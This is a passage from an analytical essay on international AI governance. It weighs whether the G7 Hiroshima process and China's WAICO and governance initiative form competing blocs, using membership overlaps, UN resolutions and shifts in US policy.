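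Cai and Guan also doubt that the Global South will act as a bloc. They expect countries to cooperate loosely on particular problems, such as affordable computing, open models, data in local languages and AI for public services. They recommend that cooperation agreements include clauses to prevent lock-in, where a country becomes too dependent on one supplier to switch. This advice applies equally to Chinese and American suppliers.

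Most of the technology reaches these countries through companies. According to Dohmen, Chinese firms including Huawei, ZTE and SenseTime have provided tens to hundreds of millions of dollars for cables, surveillance cameras, public-sector AI and other digital projects. Workshop participants noted that China was offering model weights to every country. In May 2024 Microsoft and G42, an Emirati company, announced a $1 billion investment in Kenya, including work on AI models in local languages. Kenya joined the Friends Group that month, but none of these offers required a country to join a group or initiative.

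### Countries in both groups

Six of WAICO's 29 original signatories were on the Friends Group list of October 2025: Cambodia, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia and Serbia. SESEC and Starr both name all six as signatories. Later additions raise the overlap to at least nine countries. Senegal had joined the Friends Group by February 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement in July, and SESEC lists Vietnam and Brunei among eight countries that joined WAICO soon after the ceremony.

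| Country | Joined the Friends Group | Joined WAICO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laos | May 2024 | 16 July 2026 |
| Serbia | May 2024 | 16 July 2026 |
| Kenya | May 2024 | 16 July 2026 |
| Brunei | May 2024 | After the ceremony |
| Cambodia | September 2024 | 16 July 2026 |
| Vietnam | December 2024 | After the ceremony |
| Indonesia | Between March and October 2025 | 16 July 2026 |
| Malaysia | Between March and October 2025 | 16 July 2026 |
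| Senegal | By February 2026 | 16 July 2026 |

At least nine countries belong to both the Friends Group and WAICO. The true number could be slightly higher, because this count is based on the names of 62 of the 66 Friends and 37 of WAICO's 38 founding members. About a quarter of WAICO's members are also Friends, and all nine joined the Friends Group first.

Six of the nine are in Southeast Asia. Japan's outreach did little to discourage countries from joining the Chinese organisation, WAICO. Of the seven governments whose officials Japan hosted during one week in March 2026, five had joined before the end of the year, as had both countries whose ministers gave the keynotes in Tokyo.

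The totals of 66 and 38 are a poor measure of which side has more support in the Global South. The Friends Group total includes the G7 countries and the rest of the EU, and only about a third of the members on its October 2025 list were developing or emerging countries. WAICO members are mostly from Asia, Africa and Latin America, and SESEC's list includes 13 African countries, compared with three on the October 2025 Friends list. Joining also involves different commitments, since a Friend declares its support, while a WAICO signatory still has to ratify a treaty.

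### Indonesia, Brazil, India and South Africa

Indonesia explained its choice most fully. Angga Raka Prabowo, a deputy minister for communications and digital affairs, said WAICO was "not merely a consultative forum" but part of global governance and "equitable technology transfer", according to Starr. Indonesia therefore wanted both a voice in governance and access to technology. The deputy minister did not mention the Friends Group, but the phrase "consultative forum" describes it fairly.

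Airlangga Hartarto, Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, wanted to show that joining WAICO did not mean choosing China over the United States. He said WAICO was "not necessarily at odds" with Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI and semiconductor supply chains. Indonesia is not in Pax Silica, but Kazakhstan belongs to both. The ministers were defending a decision their government had just made, so they had reason to minimise the conflict. Still, Indonesia had joined the Friends Group only the year before and had sent someone of ministerial rank to Tokyo in March, which suggests that the ministers were sincere.

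Brazil went to Tokyo as the only observer country and signed the WAICO agreement four months later, so its interest in one effort did not keep it from engaging with the other. It may have seen more to gain from an organisation whose founding members could still influence how it worked than from a group supporting principles the G7 had already written, though this is a guess based on the timing.

India made the opposite choice from Brazil. It has been in the Friends Group since the launch, and Infosys, one of its largest technology companies, has filed a report under the Hiroshima framework. It also belongs to Pax Silica and did not join WAICO as a founding member. India's long rivalry with China probably explains the difference better than capability does, since Cai and Guan class both India and Brazil as capable enough to seek rules of their own. India also has other ways to be heard, such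 as the AI Impact Summit, which it hosted in February 2026.

South Africa signed the WAICO agreement and was not on the Friends list of October 2025, but this does not necessarily mean it rejected the G7. Only a month before the list came out, it had hosted AI ministers from the G20, which includes every G7 country.

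## Whether the two amount to competing governance blocs

Some analysts think the G7 and China are building rival systems for governing AI. Governments compete over most things, though, and a governance bloc is something stronger than competition. It is a group of states with its own rules, a membership that excludes joining a rival group, and common action against that rival. An argument that runs from two documents of October 2023 to two blocs needs four premises:

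1. China and the G7 launched their proposals as rivals.
2. The two sets of rules are incompatible.
3. Countries must choose between them.
4. Each proposal has a committed great power behind it.

Most of the analysts who lean towards this reading argue for only one or two of these, so each needs its own test.

### Timing and motive

The early case for seeing the two as competing blocs rested on timing. In *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, a guest column for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Huang called it "striking" that China announced its Initiative just before the British AI summit and a new round of G7 talks on the Hiroshima process. Huang also saw a Global South alternative to Western efforts in the AI study group that Xi had proposed to the BRICS countries in August 2023.

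Eto Naoko, a political scientist at Gakushuin University, looked at China's aims instead. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *How AI fits into China's raft of global initiatives*, which Eto wrote in December 2023, argued that Beijing probably sees AI rule-making as a competition in itself. In Eto's account, China's three earlier global initiatives were bids for influence over economics, security and values, and the AI proposal added science and technology. China has cutting-edge technology but gains by siding with developing countries, because this separates it from the other industrialised nations.

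Both accounts of China's motives are plausible, but they don't show that either proposal was a reply to the other, and the drafting history suggests neither was. Both analysts also expected some cooperation. Huang thought China's language on testing and human control was close enough to British and American proposals to allow practical talks, and Eto suggested shared rules on watermarking AI-generated images.

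Rivalry was easier to see by June 2026. On 17 June, the last day of the G7 summit in Évian, France, Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi called for a global AI cooperation organisation open to every country. The G7 leaders had been discussing whether to give only "trusted partners" access to leading American models. Quartz compared the two events and noted that China had not been invited to Évian. The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) went further, concluding that "two systems are forming" and that the timing was deliberate.

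The timing may well have been deliberate, but The Next Web offered no evidence beyond the dates. China had first proposed the organisation eleven months earlier. Xi had also spoken by phone with French president Emmanuel Macron, the summit's host, before it began.

Wang made his remarks at the launch of *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office. The paper is mostly about the world order, with AI as one example. In it, the Chinese government accuses certain countries of forming "exclusive groups and blocs", opposes "bloc politics" and wants the UN at the centre of global governance. At the launch, the economic official Zhao Haibing criticised "closed, exclusive and monopolistic approaches to tech development".

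Chinese officials were making this complaint before the Hiroshima code existed. In July 2023, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that "a certain developed country" was building "exclusive small clubs" to secure its technological hegemony. In September 2025, China warned the UN that AI governance could become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". The second phrase fits the G7 well, but Zhang was criticising the United States and its chip controls, as Huang explains. The white paper similarly attacks "a certain major power" for quitting international organisations, a description that doesn't seem to fit Japan or Canada. Much of China's hostility is towards Washington, and the G7 seems to attract some of it by association.

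### Whether the rules conflict

Habuka and Socol de la Osa take a more hopeful view in *Shaping Global AI Governance*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They argue that the Hiroshima code can connect different national rules. They start from the wide differences in AI regulation within the G7, where the EU has a detailed law while Japan and the United Kingdom prefer lighter rules for particular industries.

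A voluntary code could narrow these gaps if legislators referred to it or copied its content, companies wrote it into contracts, or courts consulted it when deciding who is liable for harm. Japan has already put the Hiroshima principles into its AI guidelines for businesses. If other countries did the same, a company could prepare for several markets at once.

The G7 had its own problem to solve, which makes it less likely that the code was aimed at China. But this doesn't show that Chinese rules could also fit the code. Habuka and Socol de la Osa hope the principles will spread to countries with other political systems, yet they also want a future version to protect free expression and prevent the use of AI to suppress dissent. Those additions would make the code harder for China to accept.

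*Diverging paths to AI governance*, written by Callegari and Alaamer for the World Economic Forum, describes the European, British, American and Chinese approaches to regulation and presents the Hiroshima process as a way for these different systems to coexist. Its case is weak where China is concerned, because it gives no example of a Chinese regulator or company taking part, and the eligibility rules for the reporting framework appear to exclude Chinese companies.

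China's own regulation is better evidence of compatibility. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private discussion among policy specialists on 23 July 2026. Participants said that Chinese AI law uses the same broad categories of risk as the international safety reports: misuse, malfunction and systemic risk. The participants were anonymous, but anyone can check this claim against the law.

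The two sets of rules look compatible on technical safety, where the October texts already overlapped. They conflict over censorship and human rights, and a more detailed G7 code would probably sharpen that conflict.

### What China and the G7 have signed together

Days after the G7 published its code, China joined all seven G7 countries and the EU at the British summit in endorsing *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), a joint statement on AI risks that created no legal duties. It included something each government could support. The signatories agreed that "the protection of human rights" needs attention, a phrase missing from the Initiative China had released two weeks earlier. They noted the relevance of "common principles and codes of conduct", which appears to refer to the G7's work. They also supported capacity building in developing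 countries, one of China's main themes, and let each country classify risks according to its own circumstances.

The UN General Assembly then adopted two resolutions on AI by consensus in 2024. The United States led the first, on safe and trustworthy AI, adopted on 21 March. China led the second, on capacity building, adopted on 1 July. Each side backed the other's text, according to the UN's records of sponsors in *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) and *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024).

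| Country | US-led resolution | China-led resolution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Original sponsor | Later sponsor |
| The other six G7 countries | Original sponsors | Later sponsors |
| China | Later sponsor | Original sponsor |
| India | Later sponsor | Not a sponsor |
| Russia | Not a sponsor | Later sponsor |

India's and Russia's behavior fit the idea of competing blocs better than the G7's or China's did. Four African countries (Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia) were original sponsors of both.

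Each side also accepted language that it would probably not have written itself. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024) records that China sponsored a text under which human rights "must be respected, protected and promoted" throughout the life of an AI system. The G7 countries sponsored one that, in the version published by the United Nations, expresses concern about "actions inconsistent with international law" holding back AI. That phrase is probably a softened version of China's complaint about coercive measures.

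Bloomberg (2024) nevertheless saw the resolutions as a contest over who writes the rules, and reported that China signed on to the American text only at the last minute. American diplomats had been trying to persuade China since December, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). At a press conference, Fu Cong, who had succeeded Zhang as China's ambassador, called the two resolutions complementary and thanked the United States for its help. He also attacked a proposed American rule on investment in Chinese AI, saying it would "divide the world in terms of the standards" and rules (Lederer, *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*, 2024).

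Bloomberg's interpretation is compatible with the sponsorship records, since two governments can compete for credit and still support the same text. Sponsorship also commits a government to little. The American resolution set out goals but created no rules, no body to enforce them and no process for drafting a treaty. Still, all the G7 countries sponsored China's resolution in 2024, whereas a competing bloc would have acted together against its rival.

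### Governments that work with both sides

At least nine countries belong to both the Friends Group and WAICO, so joining one doesn't rule out joining the other. Diplomats in several regions had already avoided choosing sides before WAICO existed.

In *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) studied 327 official AI documents published between 2015 and 2024 by ASEAN, the African Union, the G20 and Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a trade forum that includes both China and the United States. They used a language model to sort the documents by theme, then checked the quotations and developed the themes by hand. They concluded that these organisations refuse to choose between great powers and build rules around practical problems, such as farming, trade and informal work.

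ASEAN is their clearest example. In 2024 it agreed with the United States to collaborate on "interoperable AI governance approaches". That year it also "noted" the Chinese Initiative, a diplomatic term for acknowledging a proposal without endorsing it. ASEAN's wording was warmer towards Washington, yet several of its members joined China's organisation two years later.

Turobov and colleagues also found a division over data. The African Union and ASEAN want more control over data produced in their regions, while APEC and the G20 want data to flow across borders. China and the United States belong to both APEC and the G20, so this division doesn't separate the two countries.

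These findings call for some caution. Official communiqués tend to overstate the independence of whoever issues them, and the researchers belong to a Cambridge project set up to challenge the idea of an "AI arms race". The documents they studied also predate WAICO and the US government's turn against global governance. Still, the researchers would have predicted the later overlap in membership.

Pressure to choose could still come from the technology. The Next Web argued that the Global South faces "a clear choice" between expensive, restricted American models and cheap Chinese ones that anyone can download. But a company or ministry can use both. Participants in the Brookings discussion said several firms were turning to Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or affordable, and some were mixing the two.

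### Washington's change of course

Only the United States could be the committed great power behind the G7 proposal. According to the preliminary report of a UN scientific panel, as Tanner and colleagues summarise it, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. The other six G7 members and the rest of the world together have the remaining 10%.

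The premise looked sound in 2023. The United States had endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019, during Donald Trump's first term, and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. Under Biden, it backed the Hiroshima texts, the Bletchley Declaration and both UN resolutions.

Trump's second administration changed direction. In early 2025 it declined to sign the Paris AI summit declaration, which China signed. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, it complained that international bodies often promote "burdensome regulations" and listed countering Chinese influence in those bodies as a goal. Laura Caroli and Matt Mande describe what followed at the UN in CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

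The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting where all UN members can discuss AI policy. A UN advisory body recommended it in September 2024, and the General Assembly approved it by consensus in August 2025, together with the scientific panel. Guterres presented it as a complement to the work of the G7 and the OECD, so governments could take part without abandoning the Hiroshima process. The United States did not attend the launch on 25 September 2025. The day before, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

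Kratsios repeated the position in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Common Dreams. The Daily Tribune (2026) reported that this time he criticised the Global Dialogue by name for its "general atmosphere of fear". A White House adviser, Katie Strickland, still spoke at the Dialogue's first session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, about adoption and economic growth.

This policy is less clearly at odds with the Hiroshima process. The G7 code is voluntary and gives no international body control over anyone, so an American official could support it without contradiction. However, CSIS thought Kratsios was sceptical of voluntary agreements as well as UN rules. The US government also argued at the UN in 2025 that AI governance "must respect national sovereignty", wording that would fit in the Chinese Initiative.

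The Évian summit was a better test, because there the Americans were meeting with the process's other founders. AI was prominent at the summit, where the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies joined the leaders for a working lunch. The leaders issued nine documents on subjects from critical minerals to children's safety online. Tanner and colleagues found that none of them mentioned the Hiroshima process, even though the G7 had released the new version of its reporting framework only weeks before.

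The summit may have left out the Hiroshima process because the leaders were busy with Ukraine and Iran and their ministers had just dealt with the framework. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that the leaders also agreed to share data and develop common standards for assessing AI models. These commitments are close to the aims of the Hiroshima process, though they don't name it. But a government that saw the process as the core of a Western bloc would surely have wanted it mentioned, especially in a week when China was promoting an alternative.

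Japan now keeps the process going, mainly through the Friends Group, with help from the OECD, France and the American companies that still file reports. Their support is enough to maintain a voluntary code, but Japan can't offer other governments the most capable models, or threaten to withhold them, as Washington can.

China's commitment is much clearer, since it has ratified the WAICO agreement and is hosting the organisation. Some participants in the Brookings discussion still dismissed WAICO as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and thought China had built more capacity abroad by releasing open models than through diplomacy. They may be right about the results so far, but China has gone well beyond publishing a proposal.

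### China and the United States

Davutoğlu's *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race* leaves out the G7 and describes a race between Washington and Beijing. Its evidence is the national plans the two governments published within days of each other in July 2025. Davutoğlu mistakenly calls the Chinese plan the Global AI Governance Initiative, which is the 2023 text, but this doesn't affect the argument. The American plan relied on exporting American technology to allies, while the Chinese plan relied on the UN and new international institutions.

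This describes 2026 better than a contest between the Hiroshima process and the Chinese Initiative does. Washington's main project is Pax Silica, the supply-chain initiative that the State Department launched in December 2025. Ten new partners, including the EU, Germany, Argentina and Kazakhstan, joined at its second summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Pax Silica's declaration isn't binding, and several participants in the Brookings discussion questioned what it offers without a public roadmap. Others worried that Pax Silica and WAICO together would encourage people to see AI governance as a struggle between two camps.

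The Next Web described the American side as "an alliance of wealthy democracies". The Évian summit showed how uneasy that alliance was. On 12 June, three days before the summit, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its most capable models on national security grounds, and the company shut them down worldwide. According to *Six takeaways from the G7 summit in Évian* (Bertuzzi, Liboreiro and Vakulina, 2026), America's allies realised that they too could lose access "at a moment's notice". The models came back on 1 July, according to the legal publication Lawfare, but the suspension had given the other G7 members another reason to reduce their dependence on American AI. Bitter expects them to seek both independence and cooperation, and points out that the chief executive of a leading AI company from each G7 country attended the summit.

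At Évian, the G7 acted together against Chinese policy on trade, urging countries with large surpluses, meaning China, to avoid "distortive policies". On AI, the closest thing to common action was the proposed "trusted partner" programme, which would restrict excluded countries' access to models, whatever rules they followed at home. American and Chinese officials had said in May that they would work together on AI safeguards, though they gave few details.

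Neither power has made its partners choose so far: Kazakhstan, for example, belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO.
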